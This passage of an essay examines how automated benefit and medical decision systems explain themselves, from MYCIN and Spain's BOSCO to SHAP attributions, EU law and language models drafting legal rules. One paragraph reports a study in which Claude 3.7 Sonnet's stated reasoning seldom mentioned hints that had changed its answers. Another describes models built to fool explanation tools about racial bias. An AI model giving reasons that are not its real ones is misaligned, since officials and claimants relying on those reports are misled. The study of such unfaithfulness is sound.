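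Clancey's simplest example was a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled that as a newcomer in 1975 he understood every word of the rule but not why it was correct. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to accept stained teeth if no other drug will cure a dangerous infection, while a doctor who sees only the rule can just obey it or ignore it.

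MYCIN's rules also didn't record the strategy behind their order. The program considered whether an infection was meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial because somebody had written the conditions in that order. It tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them, so often the only reason it asked about one thing before another, such as alcohol before steroids, was the order of the rule numbers. Some conditions had a purpose that nobody had recorded. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic, but the age had no medical significance and only kept the program from asking about a child's drinking. A trace, the record of which rules the program used, would list both conditions without showing this difference.

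Clancey reported that when the group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. He thought that experts skip the intermediate steps because these stay the same from one patient to the next. Explaining a rule therefore takes another round of knowledge acquisition, which a builder with a deadline has little reason to do because the program doesn't need the extra knowledge to reach its answer.

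Clancey did some of this work himself, writing a program that restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in an infection: an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule that linked alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program's explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. After the program set aside conditions that only screened out pointless questions or described the context, the vast majority of rules had just one condition that needed such an explanation. But Clancey found no natural place to stop explaining. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding, so the right amount of detail depends on what the listener already knows.

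In the 1980s Clancey treated a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he was more cautious and preferred to call it a design rationale, which should record what was wrong with the previous version. People can find reasons for or against almost any rule, so a stated reason does not prove the rule right.

The reason for a rule in a benefits program is usually easier to record than the reason for a medical rule, because a benefits rule should rest on a provision of law. The Nationality Act team put the section number into each conclusion. If Colorado's programmers had done the same, the income limit for cancer patients would have stood out, because there was no provision to cite for it. A trace of a Robodebt bill would have shown the averaging step, but not that the step lacked a legal basis.

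### BOSCO: a refusal without a reason

In Spain, households that the law classes as vulnerable can get a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. They apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program that belongs to the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO shows that the applicant qualifies, does not qualify, or could not be fully checked, and it gives a reason only in the last case. The company therefore can't tell a refused applicant which condition failed, and the applicant has no other way to find out.

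In 2018 Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public bodies, asked for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted everything except the code. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the organisation revealed that same year that significant errors in the program kept eligible people from getting the discount. Civio later told the courts that BOSCO wrongly refused widows and required large families to give a consent that the regulations did not mention.

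Two courts refused Civio access to the code. They accepted that it was the state's intellectual property, and that an attacker could study it for unknown flaws and use them to reach records of income, disability or gender violence. The state's lawyers added that BOSCO was only a tool within a procedure whose outcome anyone could still challenge in the usual way. Applicants do have that formal right, but they have little to challenge if they do not know why they were refused.

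Spain's Supreme Court overturned those judgments on 11 September 2025. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) starts from the duty to give reasons for administrative acts, which in Spain covers automated ones. BOSCO's code is meant to translate the regulations into computer language, so the court held that the reasons for its decisions lie in the parameters its designers chose. The ministry had offered a description of how the program worked, but the court considered it insufficient because nobody could use it to check exactly whether the instructions matched the law. The court also noted that an automatic program repeats a single error in case after case.

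The court then weighed the state's objections. It reasoned that intellectual property chiefly protects people who invest in order to sell, and the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty. Conditions on Civio's use of the code would deal with most of the remaining risk. On security, according to the state's own expert report, disclosure makes the flaws in any program more serious. The court reasoned that if this were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. Outside scrutiny can also expose flaws early, and Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

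The ruling gives Civio the right to BOSCO's code, but for other systems it holds only that transparency may sometimes require disclosure, so the interests must be weighed again in each new case. Civio reported that it was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) describes a similar dispute over an AI system that matches unemployed people with jobs in Galicia. The regional government and its transparency commission refused to release the model, citing the lost return on their investment and unspecified security problems.

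The court was right that a description can't reveal a coding mistake like Colorado's. But Civio had found errors six years earlier without the code, which suggests that specifications and test results are also worth demanding. Source code would not have helped a refused widow much. She needed a sentence stating which condition she had failed, on what figures, and under which article. MYCIN could produce the equivalent in the 1970s, and BOSCO's regulations already supply the justification that Clancey had to reconstruct.

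### What a feature attribution tells

A learned system has no rule to print, but its builders can offer a feature attribution, a list of numbers that shows how much each input raised or lowered one person's score. A popular method, SHAP, uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a game among the players.

Suppose a city scores benefit claims from 0 to 100 and investigates every claim above 35. In this invented example, only two inputs matter.

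| Recent change of address | Irregular income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 20 |
| No | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 60 |

A claimant with both a change of address and irregular income scores 60, which is 50 points more than a claimant with neither. To divide the 50 points, the method adds the two features one at a time in every possible order and averages the points each one adds. Adding the change of address first raises the score from 10 to 20, a gain of 10. Adding it after irregular income raises the score from 30 to 60, a gain of 30. Its average gain is 20. For irregular income, the gains are 20 and 40, which average 30. The claimant learns that the change of address contributed 20 points and the irregular income 30.

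This division of the score is correct but easy to misread. Without the move, the claimant would have scored 30 and not been investigated. But the claimant may subtract 20 from 60, get 40, and conclude that the city would have investigated anyway. The two features reinforce each other, which an average does not show. Smart Check avoided this problem because its score was the sum of a contribution from each input.

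The numbers also depend on which claimant the agency uses for comparison. If the typical claimant has irregular income and has not moved, the starting point is 30 instead of 10. The method then assigns all 30 remaining points to the move and none to the income, although neither the formula nor the claimant has changed.

Attribution does not justify the score, just as MYCIN's trace did not justify its rules. The address may matter because people who move forget to report the move, or only because investigators used to check movers more often. A sceptical doctor could at least have asked Victor Yu why he chose a particular factor in MYCIN. Nobody chose the 60 in the table, so justifying it would require studying the past cases and how the city selected them.

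Developers can also build a model to produce misleading attributions. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that judged real people by race alone but ignored race in the artificial cases that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, generate to test a model. The resulting explanations often attributed the decisions to harmless inputs. An agency would have to do this deliberately, but the possibility makes its explanation weak evidence when it is defending a decision in court against a claim of discrimination.

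### What European law requires

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice determine how much explanation a person in the EU can demand. Both interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

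The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and the agency would not tell her how it had weighted her data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have had to explain the decision, and it did not know how the score was calculated. BOSCO's applicants were in much the same position, since the company knew only the result and the ministry never dealt with them.

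The other ruling, from February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the credit company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the person may see.

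By that standard, "you would not have been selected if you had not moved" is a more useful explanation for the claimant in the example than being told that the move counted for 20 points. Clancey's experts gave explanations of the kind the court seems to want. One MYCIN rule divided protein levels in the spinal fluid into five bands, each with its own certainty factors for four types of meningitis. The expert explained that a low value suggests a virus, and a high one suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis.

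The Tribunal Supremo distinguished this right from the one it gave Civio. It said that the GDPR's duty to explain the logic does not require releasing source code, though it does not rule out release. The affected person can claim an explanation, while a watchdog that wants to check the whole program has to rely on public information laws.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision that seriously affects them on the output of certain "high-risk" systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right still applies when an official makes the final decision.

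Under the Act's original timetable, the right was available from 2 August 2026. But in 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, a benefit claimant can probably do little with it before then.

Even then, the Act may not cover hand-coded programs. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that infer from encoded knowledge, but excludes systems that use rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission listed expert systems among the techniques covered and gave early programs for medical diagnosis as an example. MYCIN would therefore count as AI. BOSCO, which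 checks applicants against conditions in a regulation, probably would not, although the guidelines don't bind the courts and nobody has tested the point there.

The AI Act's line between the systems it covers and those it excludes is hard to justify from the claimant's side. The Nationality Act program drew inferences from rules that people had written, so it fits both categories. The same benefit rule might even fall under the AI Act if an agency runs it on an inference engine, but outside it if the agency writes it in ordinary code. When a simple hand-coded program handles a claim with no real human decision, the claimant still has a right to an explanation under the GDPR, which covers automated processing of any kind. If an official decides with the program's help, the claimant may have no such right under either law and must rely on their country's ordinary duty to give reasons.

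### Which decisions are easier to contest

A decision by a hand-coded system is easier to contest, provided that the person receives the facts used, the rule applied and the provision behind it. Each of these is either right or wrong, and one mistake can be enough to overturn the decision. The program also needs to explain why a rule did not apply, as MYCIN could when doctors asked afterwards. People refused a benefit usually want to know why an exemption did not apply to them. A trace of the rules that fired won't show that the programmers forgot an exemption, but a list of the exemptions the program considered would.

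A person can correct a wrong input to a learned system but can hardly refute its score. If the city's formula accurately gives a claim a 60 per cent chance of containing an error, about 40 of every 100 such claims will be sound. An honest claimant who proves that hers is one of them has not shown that the formula is wrong. She would do better to challenge what the formula was trained to predict, the choice of past cases used to train it, or the difference in how it treats groups, but she would need other people's records and a statistician.

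How much this matters depends on how the agency uses the score. If the score only selects claims for a check, as in Rotterdam, the decision that follows should rest on evidence that the person can dispute, though a home visit cannot be undone. The person does not get this later chance to dispute the evidence when a formula determines the outcome directly.

Idaho used a formula of that kind, fitted to past spending, to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid. When it cut many of those budgets, the state at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. A federal court ordered its release, the claimants' experts found serious faults in the data behind it, and in 2016 the judge ruled that the state's method violated the claimants' constitutional right to due process. So people can challenge a learned formula once a court has ordered its release, while simple rules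 such as BOSCO's can remain hard to challenge for years. A claimant could not have fought either case alone. The Idaho case needed a class action backed by civil liberties lawyers, and Civio spent almost seven years in a dispute over a discount on electricity bills.

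## Do language models remove the bottleneck?

Hand-coded systems need an expert's knowledge as rules, and learned systems need it as labelled cases. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can use knowledge written as ordinary prose and has already learned much of what people have written down. Researchers and agencies have used such models to write rules, work out experts' know-how from records of their work, learn from experts directly, and decide cases from written instructions. Companies replace their models every few months, so a finding may hold only for the versions tested.

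### Writing the rules

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used a language model instead of an expert to fill knowledge bases. Their program prompted the model with a topic, such as Plato, for a set number of related concepts and the links between them. It turned the answer into Prolog statements, then repeated the prompt for each new concept. They ran it on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, and checked ten random lines per topic by hand. Of the 250 lines checked for each model, two of Claude's and one of GPT-4.1's were wrong.

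The knowledge was also very cheap. An hour of computing, at about $10.50, would yield an estimated 25,000 facts, or more than 20 for a cent. Dividing Cyc's total cost by its number of assertions gives nearly $7 each. The comparison favours the model, because Cyc's staff were recording common sense that few people had bothered to write down, whereas the model was producing facts, such as details of Plato's life, that encyclopaedias already contain.

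The accuracy figures are also generous, because for each concept the program added one line declaring that the concept existed and another linking it to the previous one, and such lines can hardly be wrong. Nobody counted omissions. Most of the lines were facts, not rules for deciding a case. PUFF's physiologist had supplied rules that no textbook contained, and a language model can't reproduce rules that nobody has written down.

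Checking still took a lot of work. Garrido-Merchán and Puente tried to automate it by comparing 76 facts with Wikidata, a public database. Their program marked 26 as contradicted, but 24 of those results were its own mistakes. For example, it had looked up *Hamlet* and found the 1948 film. A person had to sort the two real errors from the false alarms.

Benefits law suits a language model better, because the knowledge is already on paper. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a Georgetown University report published by the Digital Government Hub in March 2025, describes trials on the rules for food stamps and Medicaid in seven American states. In one trial, the researchers loaded the official manuals, some over 1,000 pages long, into a search program that passed the most relevant passages to GPT-4o. Two reviewers scored 228 answers from 1 to 5, and the answers averaged about 4.5 for accuracy but only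 2.5 for completeness.

The worst answer came from GPT-4o, which was asked who qualifies for food stamps in Georgia. It began its list with people aged 53 to 59, apparently because it mistook a passage about work requirements for the whole policy. A 30-year-old reading it might have concluded that there was no point in applying. The scores are rough, since neither reviewer was an expert in the states' policies, and some prompts limited answers to 500 words, which made omissions inevitable. Georgetown's researchers concluded that models could help to turn policy into code, especially where the logic was simple, but that complex rules still needed outside knowledge and human review. The documents caused some of the trouble, since part of California's Medicaid plan existed only as scanned pages with revoked rules crossed out in pen.

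Models have improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model wrote short programs to decide whether a Korean company counted as small or medium-sized on a given date, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. The answer depends on a statute, a decree, a table of revenue limits and the transitional clauses ("addenda") at the end of an amending law. Bae, who is not a lawyer, also wrote a rule by hand. He compared the models' programs with that rule, and then with the status that companies had stated in 10,901 annual reports.

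| What Gemini 3.8 Flash received | Agreement with Bae's rule | Agreement with the companies' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Provisions that a search program selected | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| A fixed list of the main provisions for that date | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Current law only | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| No law at all | 93.9% | 86.6% |

When Gemini was given the right provisions, its programs matched the companies' reports as often as Bae's own rule did (89.1 per cent). The four models wrote nearly all their programs within two days. The bottleneck has largely gone for first drafts of rules that are already written down.

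The table also shows how easily a tester can overrate such a draft. Supplying the right law improved the programs by 5 percentage points when they were judged against Bae's rule, but by 2.4 when they were judged against the companies' reports. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a program that copies Bae's rule faithfully loses marks wherever the rule is wrong, but Bae found that the drop was larger than this alone would produce. The reports are imperfect too, since companies assess their own status and sometimes repeat last year's sentence. They are still a better check than the author's own reading, just as an outside physician was a better check on PUFF than the man who had supplied its rules.

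One clause let companies that were small under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded new limits introduced in 2015. For these companies' 2015 reports, Claude Opus 5.5's programs were right 93.5 per cent of the time when the model had the clause, and 34.8 per cent when the list of provisions left it out. Another program, written from current law alone, gave these companies an ordinary three-year grace period instead. Its answers were right up to 2017 but wrong afterwards, so tests on only the early years would have missed the error.

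The same clause is also ambiguous about whether the protected companies lose the ordinary grace period permanently or only while the protection lasts. The two readings give different answers in 189 cases, and the companies' reports support the stricter reading in 130 of them. A practising lawyer agreed with the stricter reading but recommended presenting both, since no court or ministry had settled the point. Any working program has to adopt one reading. If a model writes the program, the model selects the reading, and an official who only checks that the code runs will not learn that another was possible.

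Careful readers also miss mistakes. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the author recalls asking a January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 to translate four legal statements into logic, and not noticing three of its errors until he wrote the paper. Four translations by an old model prove little about current models, but errors are hard to see in code that looks right. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) proposes having the model write Python that puts rules, exemptions and cross-references in separate, labelled parts, so that a compliance officer can compare each part with its provision and run tests on it. That makes a forgotten exemption easier to find if the officer knows the exemption exists.

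### Working out what experts do

Much expertise is not based on a statute. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could put into words what experts could not. The study used short exchanges between children and maths tutors, each ending in a child's mistake, along with the reply a novice had given and the one an expert would have given. GPT-4o read 320 of these and wrote out the experts' thinking as a list of steps. The study compared this list with a three-step guide based on earlier researchers' interviews with four expert tutors, much like those a knowledge engineer would have held.

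The researchers then recruited 500 people who had never tutored maths and kept 456 after removing those who did not follow the instructions or failed an attention check. Some groups studied one of the guides, one group studied none, and all replied to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table gives the average distance between a novice's score and an expert's.

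| Guide the novices studied | Gap behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account, from interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, written without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, written from the 320 exchanges | −0.09 |

Using only its general knowledge, GPT-4o produced a guide about as good as the one from the interviews, without taking any expert's time. The records added something that the experts had not managed to say, as the examples did in the soybean experiment. The guide from the exchanges did better than every other guide by a statistically significant margin.

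Novices who used it wrote far more caring replies than those who used the interview guide, but their replies were not significantly more useful. One step was to acknowledge the child's effort first, and about 60 per cent of their replies opened with something like "Great job". The interview guide had listed encouragement only as one of ten options. This is a fair but small example of tacit knowledge, since the experts acknowledged effort first without thinking it worth reporting. Nobody measured whether children learned more. When eight experienced tutors scored a sample of replies, their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but only moderately on usefulness (0.54).

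The team repeated the part of the study in which a model wrote the replies, and the result held with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It did not hold with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, whose guides did worse than the experts' own.

An agency could try the same thing with its caseworkers' files, which would save months of interviews. Someone would still have to decide which caseworkers' decisions to copy. Amsterdam's caseworkers were more likely to investigate Dutch applicants and women without cause, and a model reading their files might well include that bias in its guide. A written guide has an advantage over a fitted formula here, because a supervisor can read the biased step and delete it. A bias that the model follows but does not write down would be harder to catch.

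### Teaching the model

Companies that build language models also want specialists' reasoning, as training examples. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, argue that experts write such examples badly on their own, because they leave out their hesitations and whatever seems obvious to them. They propose that a knowledge engineer question the expert aloud. The engineer should know enough to follow the expert and know exactly where that understanding stops, which they call "calibrated ignorance". The most valuable question is what would follow if a condition the expert had assumed without mentioning it were different. Shadbolt's interviewers had a very similar question on their list.

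What interviews with experts produce has changed more than how they are done. Because a language model can learn from ordinary language, Zou and Xu keep the edited transcript, including false starts, instead of turning the conversation into rules. They estimate that an hour of conversation gives 10 to 20 examples, not counting the time needed for transcription and editing. By comparison, PUFF's engineers worked about sixteen hours for each hour they spent with their physiologist.

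Zou and Xu's evidence that dialogue produces better examples is thin. One expert on fiction produced 20 examples through dialogue and 20 by writing alone, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) rated them blind. The dialogues scored 4.80 for the naturalness of the reasoning, against 1.30 for the written pieces, but a transcript of someone thinking aloud will nearly always sound more natural than an essay. The difference in the completeness of the reasoning was not statistically significant, and the written pieces contained more information. Zou and Xu were themselves the engineer and the expert, and they did not train a model on either set to see which gave better results.

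Experts can also teach by writing marking criteria. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or deduct them for recommending a dangerous dose. A model then applies the criteria to each reply. Most criteria belong to a single conversation, much as a ripple-down rule belongs to the case that prompted it, so a physician never has to define good medical advice in general. That is easier than what MYCIN's specialists had to do, but each physician still wrote about 185 criteria on average. When treatments change, somebody has to find and update the criteria that reward the old ones.

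### The prompt as the knowledge base

An agency can skip all of this and tell a model in prose how to decide. The prompt then serves as the knowledge base and the model as the inference engine, but the model also adds knowledge that nobody at the agency chose. According to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), American states now use AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits.

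Early in 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, wrote a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings that June. Lavingia had prompted an older, general-purpose language model to mark a contract as "munchable" if, for instance, it was too far removed from patient care or the department's own staff could easily do the work. The program marked more than 2,000. It gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never advise anyone simply to run his code and act on the results.

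A current model could read each contract in full and would probably get the values right. But it could not determine from a contract whether the department's staff were able to take over the work, because that depends on who works there and how busy they are. A knowledge engineer would have learned this from the first contracting officer they spoke to. Even with a better model, someone in charge of the department has to decide how far from a patient's bedside a service must be to count as dispensable, and the prompt left that decision to the software.

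Language models do overcome one old obstacle. Hand-coded programs can't apply open-textured terms, which is why the Nationality Act program could only assume that Peter was of good character. For the exemptions in the new Medicaid work rules, a model can read a doctor's letter and assess whether the patient's condition seems "serious or complex". Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) argues that AI could help with these rules if states deploy it carefully. But the model will produce an answer for every letter, even if the state has never worked out what "complex" means. If the supplier replaces the model, some letters may get a different answer even though nobody at the agency has changed the prompt.

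Language models make updating easier in one respect. When Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may", the job-seeker software needed a new step, whereas a prompt would have needed one new sentence. But somebody would still have had to notice the amendment. Changing a sentence in a prompt can also affect unrelated cases, so the agency would need a set of decided cases to rerun, as PUFF's builders did with their 107.

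A model will also give reasons for its decision, but they may not be the real ones. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Shoppers who chose the stockings on the right did not mention position as a reason either. MYCIN's trace could be shallow, but it always listed the rules that the program had used. An official who signs a refusal letter based on a model's reasons has to check them against the file and the law, because they are not a record of how the model decided.

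### Rules inside the model, or beside it

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no one will ever write down what makes language models valuable. If a set of human-readable rules described everything a language model does, it would be an expert system. Since expert systems have proved weaker than language models, he concludes that no such rules can exist and that the abilities that distinguish the models must be ones rules can't capture. He illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable, whose cuts depend on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the force he applies, each of which depends on the others.

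The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The expert systems that language models outperformed were ones people had written, with at most some thousands of rules. A set of rules that described a whole language model would be vastly longer, and by assumption it would perform identically to the model. The history of XCON and MYCIN supports only the narrower claim that people could not write enough rules, or keep them current, to match what models learn from text. In practice this distinction often makes little difference, since nobody could read the longer set either. The tutoring study mildly supports Cheng, because GPT-4o's guide got slightly worse when the researchers forced it into three steps. But with eight steps on a page, novices caught up with experts, so a good part of the skill could be put into words.

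The argument matters less for a benefits agency than for a butcher, because much of the agency's work is applying rules that a legislature has already written. The agency also has to show the claimant that the decision follows from those rules. That is the main reason to pair a language model with explicit rules, using the model to interpret text and the rules to determine the outcome. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tests a version of this approach. A model translates the facts of a tax case into Prolog, and a Prolog program calculates the tax. The strong results depended on people having already translated the tax statute by hand. When models also had to translate the relevant rules, the smaller ones solved no more than a handful of cases, but for OpenAI's o3 this was the most successful method. Bae's results suggest that newer models have since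 made drafting the rules much easier.

Pairing a language model with a rule-based program has practical benefits however capable the model is. The program always gives the same answer for the same facts. An expert can correct a single rule, and a tester can run the program on ten thousand old cases before it is used on new ones. If the model's translation doesn't run, the program gives no answer and the case can go to an official, whereas a model asked directly for a figure will nearly always supply one.

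Scientists have made the same case for their own field. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) argues for joining learning systems to logic and probability, and points to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam expressed rival hypotheses as logical statements, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised their probabilities. The analogy with government is limited because an experiment can disprove one of Adam's hypotheses within days, whereas a wrongly refused claimant has to appeal, and many never do.

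Someone also has to keep understanding the rules. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, warns that people who get reliably correct answers from a model lose the incentive to learn the reasons behind them. Agency staff who no longer know why a rule exists will struggle to see that a new draft of it is wrong. Colorado's programmers had the same difficulty because they had never known why the rules existed.

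The weakest point of the pairing is where the model turns a person's circumstances into the program's inputs. If the model reads a doctor's letter and records "no serious condition", the program will correctly apply the law to a false fact. The claimant can fix the error only if the agency shows her what the model recorded. Sometimes the papers don't contain the necessary fact. Bae examined a sample of the cases where his rule disagreed with the companies' reports. About a third seemed to depend on whether a larger group owned or controlled the company, and his program had no data on owners.
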